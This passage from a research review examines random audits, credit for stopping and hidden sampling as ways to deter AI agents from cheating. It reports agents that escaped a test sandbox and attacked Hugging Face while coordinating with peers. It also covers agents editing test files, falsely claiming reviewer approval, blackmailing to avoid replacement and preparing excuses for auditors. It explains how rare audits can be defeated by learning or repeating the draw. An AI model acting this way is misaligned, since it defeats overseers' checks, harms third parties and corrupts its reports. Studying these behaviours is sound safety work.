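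Rare audits with severe sanctions are therefore the easiest to defeat by learning the draw. At a 90% audit rate, the agent usually learns that it has to behave, so the information is worth at most 0.3 to it. At 1%, the agent nearly always learns that it is free to violate, and the information is worth up to 2.97. Gans and Holden point this out because large sanctions make rare audits look sufficient.

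If the overseer must make the draw before the agent acts, cryptography can keep the selection secret and still prevent the overseer from changing it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) describes a *sealed* audit that does this. Before the first task arrives, the auditor picks a random sample and publishes a code that reveals nothing about the choice but would expose any later change to it. The auditor reveals the sample only after the work is done. The AI system can't tell from anything it sees whether a task is in the sample, so the failure rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use. Outsiders can also use the code to check that the overseer kept its commitment.

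The paper compares this with audits that use separate test cases, which the system may recognize. If the system has a true failure rate of 10%, recognizes 80% of the test cases, and fails 90% less often on those, the audit measures a failure rate of 2.8%.

A cheat who can't see the draw may still be able to repeat it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) considers someone who submits data for a random check and can secretly start again if the check selects the bad item. At a 10% audit rate, deterring a cheat who has only one attempt takes a sanction of nine times the gain. With five hidden attempts, the bad item is exposed only if all five draws select it. The chance of that is 1 in 100,000, so the sanction has to be 99,999 times the gain. An AI agent that can restart a task or spawn a copy of itself could do much the same, so the overseer has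 to include abandoned attempts in the record.

### Tasks that have no honest solution

An agent facing an impossible task has little reason to stop if giving up earns nothing and a detected violation forfeits only the task's reward. If the reward is 1, an unauthorized attempt reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01, and the overseer detects the attempt with probability q, then the attempt has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − 0.01. Stopping has a payoff of zero, so the attempt is better unless the probability of detection is at least 99%.

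The provider can instead give the agent credit for stopping. With detection at 20%, a credit of 0.79 makes stopping as good as the unauthorized attempt. Unlike sanctions, credit also works when the agent can erase the evidence. In the earlier example, the agent gained 3 from a violation and could give up 2 to erase all trace of it. If honestly stopping is worth 1.5, a violation improves on it by only 1.5, which is less than the 2 the agent loses by erasing the evidence. The weaker form of concealment still leaves the agent better off than stopping, but a finite sanction can deter it. With S at 250, auditing 1% of steps is enough.

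Gans and Holden link this to work by Nussim and Tabbach (2009), who showed that a better legal alternative reduces both crime and the effort criminals spend on avoidance, while harsher enforcement reduces only crime.

Credit for stopping can lead agents to give up on tasks that are hard but possible. An agent with a 40% chance of honestly earning a reward of 1 has an expected reward of 0.4, so it does better by giving up for a credit of 0.5. The overseer can lower the credit, which weakens deterrence, or audit claims that a task is impossible. Such claims may be easier to check on some tasks than on others, since a faulty test is often visible in the test file, while an unsolved security challenge may just need a better attacker.

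Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches similar conclusions from evolutionary reasoning. Hochberg considers a developer who notices misbehaviour and adds a training penalty for each instance a monitor detects. On tasks the system is confident it can solve, the penalty can restore honest effort. On tasks where it is not confident, the penalty replaces open cheating with hidden cheating if the penalty avoided outweighs the effort of concealment and hidden cheating is more rewarding than honest work. On unsolvable tasks where cheating and concealment take little effort, only near-certain detection deters hidden cheating.

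The agreement matters because the two models describe different processes. In Gans and Holden's model, an agent understands the audit rule and chooses its best response. In Hochberg's model, training with imperfect detection selects for hidden cheating, as a pesticide selects for resistant insects. Training may then seem to have corrected the cheating when it has only made it harder for the monitor to detect. Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one, since a growing gap between their results would suggest concealment. Hochberg also finds that a penalty alone selects for concealment, but withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task can't be solved, does not always do so.

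The provider also wants an agent that has broken a rule to stop and report the breach, but a fine lenient enough to encourage confession may be too small to deter violations. Suppose the agent gains 3 from the breach and expects to lose 2 if it says nothing and carries on. It will confess only if the fine for a confessed breach is below 2, but a fine below 3 doesn't deter the breach. Gans and Holden suggest a separate, larger sanction for carrying on. If that raises the expected loss from carrying on to 5, a fine of 4 deters the breach and still makes confession the better option afterwards. This works only if the agent can't easily carry on without leaving evidence and the fine can be set as high as 4.

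### The July 2026 incident

The model's main application is to the agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests that kept attacking other systems to defeat a check that did not exist. The tests, called ExploitGym, asked each agent to exploit a specific vulnerability and submit a string of text, or flag, as proof. Agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *AI Safety* (2026), about 1,200 agents had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack. No outside attacker directed them, and *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) notes that the agents with impossible tasks were the ones that looked for a way to cheat. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), OpenAI's investigation identified an unreleased research model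 as the main driver.

Those are observations, as is the finding from an independent investigation by the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research that agents looked for stolen access largely to learn how the scorer worked, and that some developed ways to misrepresent what they had done. The evidence about motives is less solid than the evidence about actions. It comes from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning and often run to millions of tokens each. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the transcripts and still doubted whether its AI assistants had reported their contents accurately.

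In Gans and Holden's interpretation, the incident met the first of their three conditions but not the other two. The first held because evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it that investigators observed. The second failed because OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, which made information about it valuable to the agents. The third failed because the agents had little credit to lose. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, and the grader gave credit only for a correct flag. The worst outcome the agents expected was disqualification, which would lose them only that credit, and agents that thought they were already disqualified had nothing left to lose.

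This account explains why the agents would try to defeat a check instead of giving up, which too little oversight alone doesn't explain. The agents expected more oversight than there was. But the explanation is after the fact, and the paper has no experiment in which similar agents get credit for stopping. The account also models a single agent weighing its own payoffs, so it leaves out the agents' influence on one another and can't be used to estimate how much that influence contributed to the incident. *AI Safety* describes one agent that recognized an attack as outside the intended scope and then justified its actions by what its peers were doing.

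Other evidence on how often agents hide things is mixed. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, including cases where agents falsely claimed a reviewer's approval. In Ghosh's tests, the cheats that remained after a warning did not move to a channel falsely described as unrecorded, but there were only four of them.

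### Whether agents know the odds

Gans and Holden assume that the agent perceives the lottery correctly. Their leading example contradicts this, because the agents in the incident believed in a check that OpenAI's grader never performed. The formulas still work if p is the audit probability as the agent perceives it. But the overseer controls only the real audit rate, and the agent's estimate of it can be too high or too low. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* allows for agents that underestimate a hidden audit rate, which makes them harder to deter. In the incident, overestimates led to more concealment and more attacks, because the expected sanction was too small to make stopping worthwhile.

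Rare audits leave the least room for error in the agent's estimate of the audit rate. With S at 1,000 in the earlier example, a 1% audit rate only just deters an agent that gains 3. If the agent thinks the rate is 0.5%, it expects to gain from the violation. With S at 20, the overseer has to audit 50% of steps, but a 1% larger sanction is enough to deter an agent that underestimates the rate by the same half a percentage point. Economists have long recognized that the largest possible sanctions may not be best when people misjudge their chance of being caught. An AI developer can partly compensate by doubling the sanction, but that won't deter an agent that believes there are no audits.

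An agent's beliefs can also change while it works. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm doesn't know whether its inspector can audit properly or is stuck at a low rate, and it learns from how often audits happen. For example, an AI agent that sees each audit might start out 80% sure that the overseer audits 20% of steps, and think there is a 20% chance that the rate is only 2%. It then expects about a 16% chance of an audit at the next step. After ten steps without an audit, it should think the low rate is more likely than not, and its estimate falls to about 8%. An overseer who audits 20% of steps will leave any given ten steps unaudited about 11% of the time, so deterrence can fail through bad luck alone. A clean audit can restore the agent's belief. If the agent never sees the audits, it can't infer anything from a gap between them, but it also gets no reminder that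 they happen.

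## Evidence from people: laboratory and field experiments

The theory describes how a calculating agent should respond to a hidden audit or an uncertain ending. Economists have tested people in both situations since the 1970s, first in laboratories with small cash payments and later in tax offices, building projects and call centres. People respond to both kinds of uncertainty, but less fully than the theory predicts.

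### Known and random endings

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether the game would continue, and the chance of continuing was either one-half or three-quarters. In the other half, players knew that the game would last exactly two or four rounds, which are the average lengths of the two random games. People might cooperate more in longer games whether or not they know when the game will end, so matching the lengths separates the effect of an uncertain ending from the effect of length.

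The table shows how often players cooperated after they had played three games of each kind for practice.

| Round | Random end, 3/4 chance of another round | Exactly four rounds | Random end, 1/2 chance of another round | Exactly two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 35% | 31% | 13% |
| 2 | 41% | 22% | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% | 20% | – |
| 4 | 35% | 11% | 13% | – |

In the last round of the four-round game, cooperation fell to about the 10% rate found in a game played only once. The players seem to have expected this, because they also cooperated less in the first round than players whose game ended at random. But even with a three-quarters chance of another round, more than half of the players defected from the start.

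Dal Bó also tested the threshold for cooperation directly. In theory, cooperation needs at least a 54% chance of another round with one set of payoffs and 45% with a slightly different set. When the chance was 50%, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. The theory correctly predicted more cooperation under the second set, but it was a poor guide to how much, since both players could have cooperated in every round.

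Practice changes these results a great deal. In Dal Bó's one-round games, cooperation fell from 26% in the first game to 5% in the tenth, while in games with a three-quarters chance of another round it rose from 40% to 46%. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 players and about 157,000 choices, and estimated how first-round cooperation depends on the chance of another round. These are their estimates for one standard set of payoffs.

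| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly react to the chance of another round. Raising that chance from 10.5% to 89.5% increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first game and by 61 in the fifteenth. About 60% of the growth in this effect comes from players learning to defect when another round is unlikely. Even a high chance of another round does not guarantee cooperation. In the seventh game, with a 90% chance of continuing, first-round cooperation ranged from 30% to 87% depending on the payoffs, and it was high only where cooperating was a good choice even for a player unsure what the other would do.

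*The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) appears to contradict all this. Forty pairs of students each played one long prisoner's dilemma. A quarter of the pairs knew that it would last 22 rounds, a quarter knew only that it would last at least 22, and the rest knew that a lottery after round 22 would give them either a one-sixth or a five-sixths chance of continuing. Over the first 22 rounds, cooperation was 42% with the known end, 51% with the unknown end, and 60% and 61% with the two lotteries. None of these differences was statistically significant. Cooperation dropped significantly over the last three rounds only with the known end.

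With only ten pairs in each group, a gap of nearly 20 points could easily fail to reach significance, so the experiment is weak evidence that random endings make no difference. Dal Bó and Fréchette also point out that each pair played a single game and had no chance to learn. Normann and Wallace accept something like this in a later version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma experiment* (2011), suggesting that people may need to repeat the whole game before backward induction has much effect. Their design is still informative for long AI tasks because it prevented a bad final stretch while guaranteeing every pair 22 rounds before the lottery began.

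The evidence is mixed, even when people have had practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which people chose how much to contribute to a shared fund. Contributions were no higher with a random end than with a known one, although they fell more steeply between the first and last rounds when the end was known. It is also unclear whether people who know which round is last learn to defect earlier. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) call more than half a century of evidence on that question inconclusive.

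### Guessing the last round

Some people try to guess when a game will end even when the ending is random. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had 100 students play 24 games each against a computer. The students knew that it played the grim strategy, so a single defection would end its cooperation for the rest of the game. They also knew the chance of another round, which ranged from 10% to 70% across games. The best policy was to cooperate throughout if that chance was above 50% and to defect throughout if it was below.

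First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at the lowest chance to 76% at the highest. Duffy and colleagues calculate that among beginners playing against other people, it would have risen only from about 46% to 56%. The students, who knew for certain how the other side would respond to a defection, reacted much more strongly, which is a point in favour of an overseer who announces a rule and keeps to it.

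But cooperation fell as a game went on, when it should have stayed constant. Other things being equal, students were 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the third round than in the first, and about 18 points in the fourth. Duffy and colleagues call this "sniping", after last-second bidding in online auctions. The student cooperates for a while and then defects in the round that feels like the last.

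Sniping lowered a player's expected score. A player who defects gains 45 points in that round and loses 45 in every later one. With a 70% chance of continuing after each round, there are 2.3 later rounds on average, so defecting reduces the player's expected total by 60 points, whichever round it happens in. A player who knew when every game would end could have scored 4,680 points over the experiment, compared with 4,050 for the best honest policy. Few students scored more than 4,050.

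The students who did this most had scored higher on a short reasoning test. Among those with above-median scores, cooperation was 29 points lower in the fourth round than in the first, while the others showed no clear trend. The stronger reasoners looked for a pattern in the ending where none existed, and they would have been the most likely to profit if the overseer's lottery had contained a real one. Confusion was also common. Just over half of the students went back to cooperating at least once after defecting, which could only lower their score because the computer never cooperated again after a defection. Only two of the 100 followed the best policy in every game.

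### Auctions that can close at any moment

For centuries, auctioneers have used random endings for a different purpose. In 1660, Samuel Pepys described an auction of two ships in which bidding ended when a candle went out. In auctions with a fixed closing time, such as eBay's, most bidding happens in the last few minutes, so earlier bids reveal little about what the item is worth to the bidders.

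Füllbrunn and Sadrieh (2006), in *Sudden Termination Auctions*, compared three ways of ending an auction in a laboratory experiment with 216 students. Three bidders competed for an item that had a different private value for each of them, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. In the "hard close" version, the auction lasted exactly six stages. In the "coin close" version, a coin toss decided whether it ended after the fifth or sixth stage. In the "candle" version, it could end after any stage, with a 5% chance after the first, 10% after the second and so on, so it lasted just over five stages on average.

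Students began bidding close to an item's full value to them in the first stage that might be the last. Under the hard close, experienced students' median bids stayed below 40% of that value for five stages, then jumped to nearly 100% in the sixth. Under the coin close, the jump came in the fifth stage, when about three-quarters of experienced bidders made their final bid, compared with fewer than a tenth under the hard close. In the candle auction, the median bid reached 100% of the value in the first stage.

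The coin close is a warning for overseers because randomizing between two late stopping points only makes serious behaviour start one step earlier and doesn't change the steps before that. Random stopping can affect the first step only if the process sometimes stops there.

The random close also had no measurable effect on revenue, the bidders' profits or the share of items that went to the person who valued them most (nearly 90% by the end), all of which were similar across the three versions. The random close did change when bidders revealed their true valuations. This is probably the closest available evidence on whether a random close would lead debaters to make their strongest points early, but the analogy is loose. A bidder who pays only the second-highest bid loses nothing by bidding the full value at once, whereas a debater who makes a strong point early gives the opponent time to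 answer it.

### Just after an audit

Experiments on random audits usually use a tax game. Participants receive an income, decide how much of it to declare, and are fined if an audit finds they declared too little. The best-known result is that people cheat more just after an audit. The Italian economist Luigi Mittone named this the *bomb crater effect*, after First World War soldiers who were said to shelter in fresh craters because they thought a second shell would not land in the same place.

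*Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies* (Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which 120 students at the University of Trento filed taxes 60 times. In each round, they received 1,000 units of income, taxed at 20%, and faced a 15% chance of an audit. Students caught underpaying had to pay the missing tax plus a fine of three times that amount. The 60 rounds included nine audits, which came at random intervals for one group. For the other groups, the audits were bunched early, bunched in the middle, or placed in every second round at the start.

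The drop in honesty after an audit has two main explanations. One is that people misjudge chance and believe an audit is unlikely to come twice in a row. The other is *loss repair*, in which people who have just paid a fine cheat to win the money back. Kastlunger and colleagues conclude that misjudged chance is the more likely cause and that loss repair plays a moderate part. Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger (2007), in *Misperception of chance and loss repair*, describe how, under the first explanation, the perceived risk of an audit would recover over several rounds, and honesty would recover with it.

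Neither explanation is well established. People who believe that an audit becomes more likely the longer they go without one should become steadily more honest as the wait grows, but Mittone's early experiments found no such rise. Mittone (2017), in *The Bomb-Crater Effect of Tax Audits*, looked more closely at the idea that people misjudge the chance of an audit and concluded that the existing explanations are unsatisfactory.

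A more recent experiment helps a good deal. Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, paid participants in Vienna to state their beliefs accurately, so that they could see whether the perceived risk really fell after an audit. They ran the tax game in three versions:

- When participants knew the audit probability and saw a reminder of it every round, they still thought another audit less likely just after having one, and they declared less.
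- When they knew only that the probability was constant, their beliefs fell by less, and the drop in honesty was no longer statistically significant.
- When audits went to whoever had declared least, people who had just had an audit concluded that others were more honest than they had thought, and they declared more.

In the first version, participants learn nothing from an audit because they already know the odds. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) note that in the standard economic model, such an audit should not change later behaviour. In the other two versions, participants do learn something from an audit, and what they learn works against the crater effect.

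Kasper and Rablen also found that part of the effect may come from how researchers measure it. Someone who declares all their income cannot become more honest after an audit, and someone who declares none cannot become less honest in a round without one. Around 65% of declarations in tax experiments are at one of these two extremes. When Kasper and Rablen removed the affected observations from the first version, the estimated effect of an audit on honesty changed from negative to positive. They also cite an experiment by Kasper and Alm in which people who had declared all their income declared much less in the next round, whether or not they had been audited. The evidence is therefore stronger for the mistaken belief about repeat audits than for the increase in cheating it is supposed to cause.

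Early audits seem to have lasting effects. Mittone audited some participants only in the first 30 of 60 rounds and others only in the last 30. The first group cheated less and remained more honest after the audits stopped, while the late audits did not make the second group more honest. Kastlunger and colleagues found the same benefit from early audits, but it wore off over a long stretch without any. In their second experiment, one further audit raised honesty again. An overseer of people might therefore audit often at the start and only occasionally afterwards, as a reminder.

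Laboratory comparisons also favour audits that are not purely random. Kastlunger and colleagues describe two experiments from the early 1990s, one by Collins and Plumlee and one by Alm, Cronshaw and McKee, that compared random audits with rules that target the lowest declarations. In both, people were least honest under random audits. Under the targeted rules, unlike under random audits, participants can reduce their risk of being audited by being more honest. These rules work because a low declaration is a visible sign of possible cheating, but an AI agent's violation may leave no sign that a simple rule could detect.

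### After real audits

Outside the laboratory, people mostly become more honest after an audit. Kasper and Rablen cite ten field studies with a positive average effect and two with no effect. The reasons are often specific to taxes. In British data, the tax office learned the person's true income and could tell if the next declaration was too low. In one Norwegian study, taxpayers learned what the law required. Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, likewise finds that an audit can give personal guidance to people who had made honest mistakes. This guidance would correct their mistakes even if nobody feared a second audit.

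An audit can also make people less compliant. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties* (2020), which uses random audits in Norway, contrasts deterrence with an "approval effect", in which an audit lowers a taxpayer's estimate of the chance that future evasion will be detected. Superficial audits seem to have this effect in practice. Kasper and Rablen note that people who receive only a check by post, which plausibly misses much, declare less afterwards. Studies disagree about thorough audits that find nothing wrong. Some British and American data showed less honesty after such audits, but later work on an extended version of the same British data found no change. For an overseer, this suggests that a weak audit the agent can see may be worse than none, because it shows the agent how much goes undetected.

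### Field experiments that raise the risk of a check

Studies of people who have already been audited provide little evidence about deterrence. Several field experiments have measured deterrence by changing people's risk of being checked.

The experiment most similar to spot-checking an AI system's output took place at a company whose call-centre workers raised money for charities. The workers earned more if more people pledged, so they had a reason to record pledges that people had not really made. The company called back a sample of the supposed donors to check. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) had the company vary how many of the false pledges it reported back to workers, which changed how closely the workers seemed to be watched. The company still measured the true number of false pledges throughout.

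A significant fraction of the workers made more false claims when getting caught seemed less likely, as Becker's model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond at all. Workers who thought the company treated them badly took more advantage of the weaker checks. The workers had to infer the risk from the feedback they received, so the experiment also shows that people can detect an unannounced change in an audit rate.

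Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. A project ordinarily had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In some villages, which Olken chose at random, officials were told before construction began that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the materials and labour should have cost. The gap between the reported cost and this estimate fell by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% of spending to 19%.

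About two-thirds of the missing money stayed missing even when an audit was certain. Punishment remained uncertain because the auditors mostly found faults in procedure and seldom had evidence strong enough for a prosecution. In the inspection models' terms, p rose to 100% but the chance that an audit would recognize a violation remained low. Some misconduct also changed form. In villages that expected an audit, project officials' relatives were more likely to get paid work on the road, which an audit of the accounts would not count as missing money.

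In Brazil, the federal government picks municipalities by public lottery and audits how they have spent federal funds. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) reports an experiment that raised the annual audit risk for a randomly chosen group of municipalities from about 5% to about 25%. The share of local purchasing contracts with irregularities fell by about 17 percentage points. The higher risk had no detectable effect on the quality of basic health care, or on whether municipalities followed the rules of the national cash-transfer programme. This experiment is more encouraging for random auditing than Olken's, because irregularities fell even though about three-quarters of the higher-risk municipalities could expect no audit that year. The effect sizes are not comparable, though, because Olken measured money and Zamboni and Litschig counted contracts.

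*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment that separated the effect of being threatened with an audit from the effect of having been audited. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the other half. The next year, before returns were final, it sent letters to some of the employees in the sample. Some letters said the recipient would certainly be audited, and others said the authority would audit half of the people who received the same letter. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more, and the letter promising a certain audit had a larger effect than the other letter.

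Many people cheated on income that they report themselves, and audits and letters made a difference only there. Income that an employer or a bank reports directly to the authority showed almost no evasion to begin with. If an overseer can obtain a similar independent record of an agent's actions, for instance from the system on which it runs commands, that may help more than a higher audit rate.

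*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety regulator had randomly inspected with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. After inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% relative to the comparison group, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Employers may have feared another visit, but they also had to fix the hazards that the inspector found, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from deterrence.

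Average outcomes improved in each of these experiments, but part of the problem remained in each: some call-centre workers did not change their behaviour, most of the missing road money stayed missing, and the quality of Brazilian clinics did not improve. There is less evidence that cheating moves elsewhere. Olken's village officials are the only clear case among the five, partly because few researchers measure what the auditors do not check. If Olken had measured only missing money, he would have missed the increase in hiring of relatives and seen only an improvement.

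### Human features that AI systems may lack

Some of this honesty may depend on people's dislike of risk. In the tax game of Kastlunger and colleagues, a student who declared nothing saved 200 units 85% of the time and lost 600 otherwise, for an average gain of 80 per round. Evasion would have been unprofitable on average only if the audit probability had exceeded 25%. A student who cared only about average winnings would never have paid any tax, so the students who paid did so out of caution, habit or discomfort about cheating. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes average reward, so a model trained in a game like this one would have no such reason to pay unless other training had given it one.

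Reputation also explains part of the effect of audits on people. Olken's audits had a larger effect where village officials would soon face an election, and Kasper and Rablen cite several studies in which people became more honest after seeing someone else audited. An AI agent usually has no career to protect, and one copy of a model has no information about another copy's audits unless the developer provides it. The benefit of early audits also depends on memory, so an agent that starts each job from the same state would not be influenced by an audit of an earlier job, although training on audit results could have a similar effect.

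AI agents may or may not misjudge the odds of an audit as people do. An agent that never sees its audits cannot assume it is safe right after one, and a program can easily compute that past independent draws don't affect the next. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of the belief that a chance event is unlikely to happen again soon, and the sniping students show that reasoning ability alone does not prevent this mistake.

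AI systems are probably also more responsive than the people in most of these experiments because they have more experience. In the pooled prisoner's dilemma data, the chance of another round had little effect on players in their first game but a much larger effect once they had some practice. A model in training may go through thousands of episodes, many more than a student plays in an experiment, so it has far more opportunity to adapt to the real audit rate or to a flaw in the lottery.

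AI agents may differ from people most in how similar they are to one another. When the call centre appeared to relax its checks, some workers began to cheat and others carried on as before, so the damage was limited. Similarly, more audits deter people who were nearly indifferent between cheating and complying but don't change what the rest do, which is why average effects in the field tend to be moderate. Copies of one model share the same dispositions. Different tasks and instructions will make their behaviour vary somewhat, but a small change in the audit rate could affect nearly all of them or none.

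## Experiments that tell language models they may be audited

The simplest way to test whether a language model responds to the risk of an audit is to add a sentence about audits to its instructions and change nothing else. Researchers ran several such experiments in 2026. Some models misbehaved much less when given the notice, and others barely reacted. Plainly stating the rule usually reduced misbehavior more than the notice did.

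### A stated chance of an audit

Of these experiments, only *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* varied the audit probability. Its scenario comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which a model that manages a company's email faces a threat, such as a plan to replace it. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left the model no way to achieve its goal except blackmail, though they never asked it to blackmail anyone. In the new experiment, the instructions gave the chance of an audit as 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. The models were Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1, which newer models have since replaced.

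The fall of 18 to 49 percentage points in harmful behaviour shows that the models reacted to the stated probability. It is harder to tell whether they were weighing an expected loss. A model that compared a fixed gain g with a fixed sanction S would do harm at every stated probability below g/(g + S) and at none above it. A gradual decline is also compatible with such a calculation, because different runs of one model may value the outcome differently. But a run that still ended in harm at 95% would fit only if the gain were at least 19 times the sanction.

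The sanction is also unclear. The model in this scenario already expects to be shut down, so an auditor can do little more to punish it. If the sanction S is zero, blackmail is worthwhile at any audit probability below 100%, and a model that only weighed expected gains and losses would have ignored every audit probability in the experiment. Either the models assumed some further sanction or they were responding to something else in the notice.

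The experiment also varied who would suffer if the model misbehaved. In one version the company would lay off the engineering team, and in another it would deactivate other instances of the agent. The models' reasoning generally mentioned these consequences, but harmful behaviour did not change consistently. This suggests that harm to others had little influence on the models' choices. The experiment did not test a larger sanction on the model itself, which is what the deterrence condition concerns. A better test would compare two notices with the same expected loss to the model, such as a 10% chance of a large loss and a 50% chance of a loss one-fifth the size.

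### Notices on impossible coding tasks

Coding tasks with faulty tests give a clearer measure of misbehaviour, because no correct solution can pass. Ghosh tried four sentences on Claude Sonnet 5.5, each on the same 60 tasks. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tried one notice on several models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. For example, one function had to recognize palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

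Ozer and Nti preregistered 600 episodes with five models and later added two more, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They instructed the agents to implement a specification without changing the test file and told them the task would be accepted when all tests passed. In half of the episodes, they also warned the agents that a human auditor would review every file change.

| Model | Added sentence | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
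|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Ghosh) | An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 37% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Ghosh) | A person will review the work | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Ghosh) | "This session is recorded." | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Ghosh) | Do not special-case tests | 37% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Ozer and Nti) | A human auditor reviews every file change | 97% | 75% |
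| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Ozer and Nti) | Same | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus (Ozer and Nti) | Same | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (Ozer and Nti) | Same | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Ozer and Nti) | Same | 100% | 100% |

Ghosh's results are strong for this one model. When told of an AI reviewer, Sonnet stopped cheating on 15 tasks and started cheating on one. None of the other three sentences led it to cheat on a task where it otherwise had not. When Ghosh repeated the comparison, Sonnet cheated 24 times without a notice and 6 times when told that the session was recorded. The differences between the three notices are too small to interpret, but the plain rule reduced cheating more than the AI-reviewer notice did. Sonnet cheated on seven tasks under the notice but not under the rule, and never the reverse. The sentences had no measurable effect on honest work. Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks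 in every condition, although a test with so few tasks could detect only a large drop.

Ozer and Nti's pooled result is weaker. The auditor notice cut the odds of cheating by about 40%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 65% cut to a 2% increase. After correction for testing several hypotheses, the p-value was 0.093, so they count the registered prediction as unsupported. The effect differed sharply between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 cheated less, while the other three models that cheated did not react. Ozer and Nti had not planned these comparisons by model, but the drop in Kimi K3's cheating, from 57 of 60 episodes to 26, is much too large to be explained by chance.

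The remaining two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never cheated in 120 episodes each. The same Sonnet model cheated on more than a third of Ghosh's tasks when it received no notice. The difference in tasks may explain the gap. Ozer and Nti also told every agent to follow the specification, so a few words in the ordinary instructions may affect Sonnet's behavior as much as a warning about an audit.

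The reasoning that Ozer and Nti recorded shows that an agent can think a great deal about detection and still cheat. The share of DeepSeek's cheating episodes in which the agent considered whether anyone would notice rose from 18% without the auditor notice to 53% with it. For Qwen it rose from 17% to 62%. Neither model cheated less. The notice led one Qwen agent to prepare an excuse for editing the test file, reasoning that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary". These results are a problem for the deterrence interpretation, because *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* treats the models' growing attention to the audit probability as support for it.

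The reasons models give are no better a guide to whether they respond to an auditor. In a separate part of the study, Ozer and Nti had models imagine human impulses such as stress and then choose between honesty and a shortcut in workplace dilemmas. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one model that responded to the auditor, gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals and never gave fear of getting caught as its main reason. DeepSeek gave that fear, or damage to its standing, as the main reason for 17 of its refusals, and Qwen did so for 36.

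Every notice in the table covers the whole session or every file change and presents the recording or review as certain. Random audits depend on the agent not knowing which steps someone will check, and none of these notices creates that uncertainty. The experiments also don't vary when an episode ends or whether the agent knows when it will end, so they provide no evidence about random stopping. They do give a rough upper limit on the effect of random audits that work only through a warning. A model that ignores a guaranteed review is unlikely to be deterred by a 20% chance of one, but the strong response of Sonnet or Kimi to a guaranteed review doesn't show that a 20% chance would deter them.

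### Deterrence or a reminder of the rule

An agent may also infer from an audit notice that there is something it shouldn't do. If the notice works by deterrence, we would expect the agent to move its cheating to wherever it thinks nobody is looking. Ghosh tested this with a second command-line tool, falsely described as private and unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks when it had this tool and 6 when it had only the recording notice. It never cheated through the private tool, which it used in seven episodes, mainly as a scratchpad. In one of these episodes, it later cheated with the ordinary tool and mentioned both the cheating and the private work in its final report.

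This is limited evidence against deterrence. The experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a full return to the original level of cheating, but only a 41% chance of detecting a return half that size. Sonnet may also have doubted that the tool was private.

If audit notices work by deterrence, they should also mainly affect the conduct they cover. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents into teams that shared a chat, gave each agent an impossible coding task and forbade them to discuss their tasks. They told half of the teams that a human auditor would review the chat. Agents in these teams broke the rule in 6.3% of cases, compared with 3.2% in the other teams. Their rate of cheating on the code, which the notice didn't mention, was about 6 percentage points lower.

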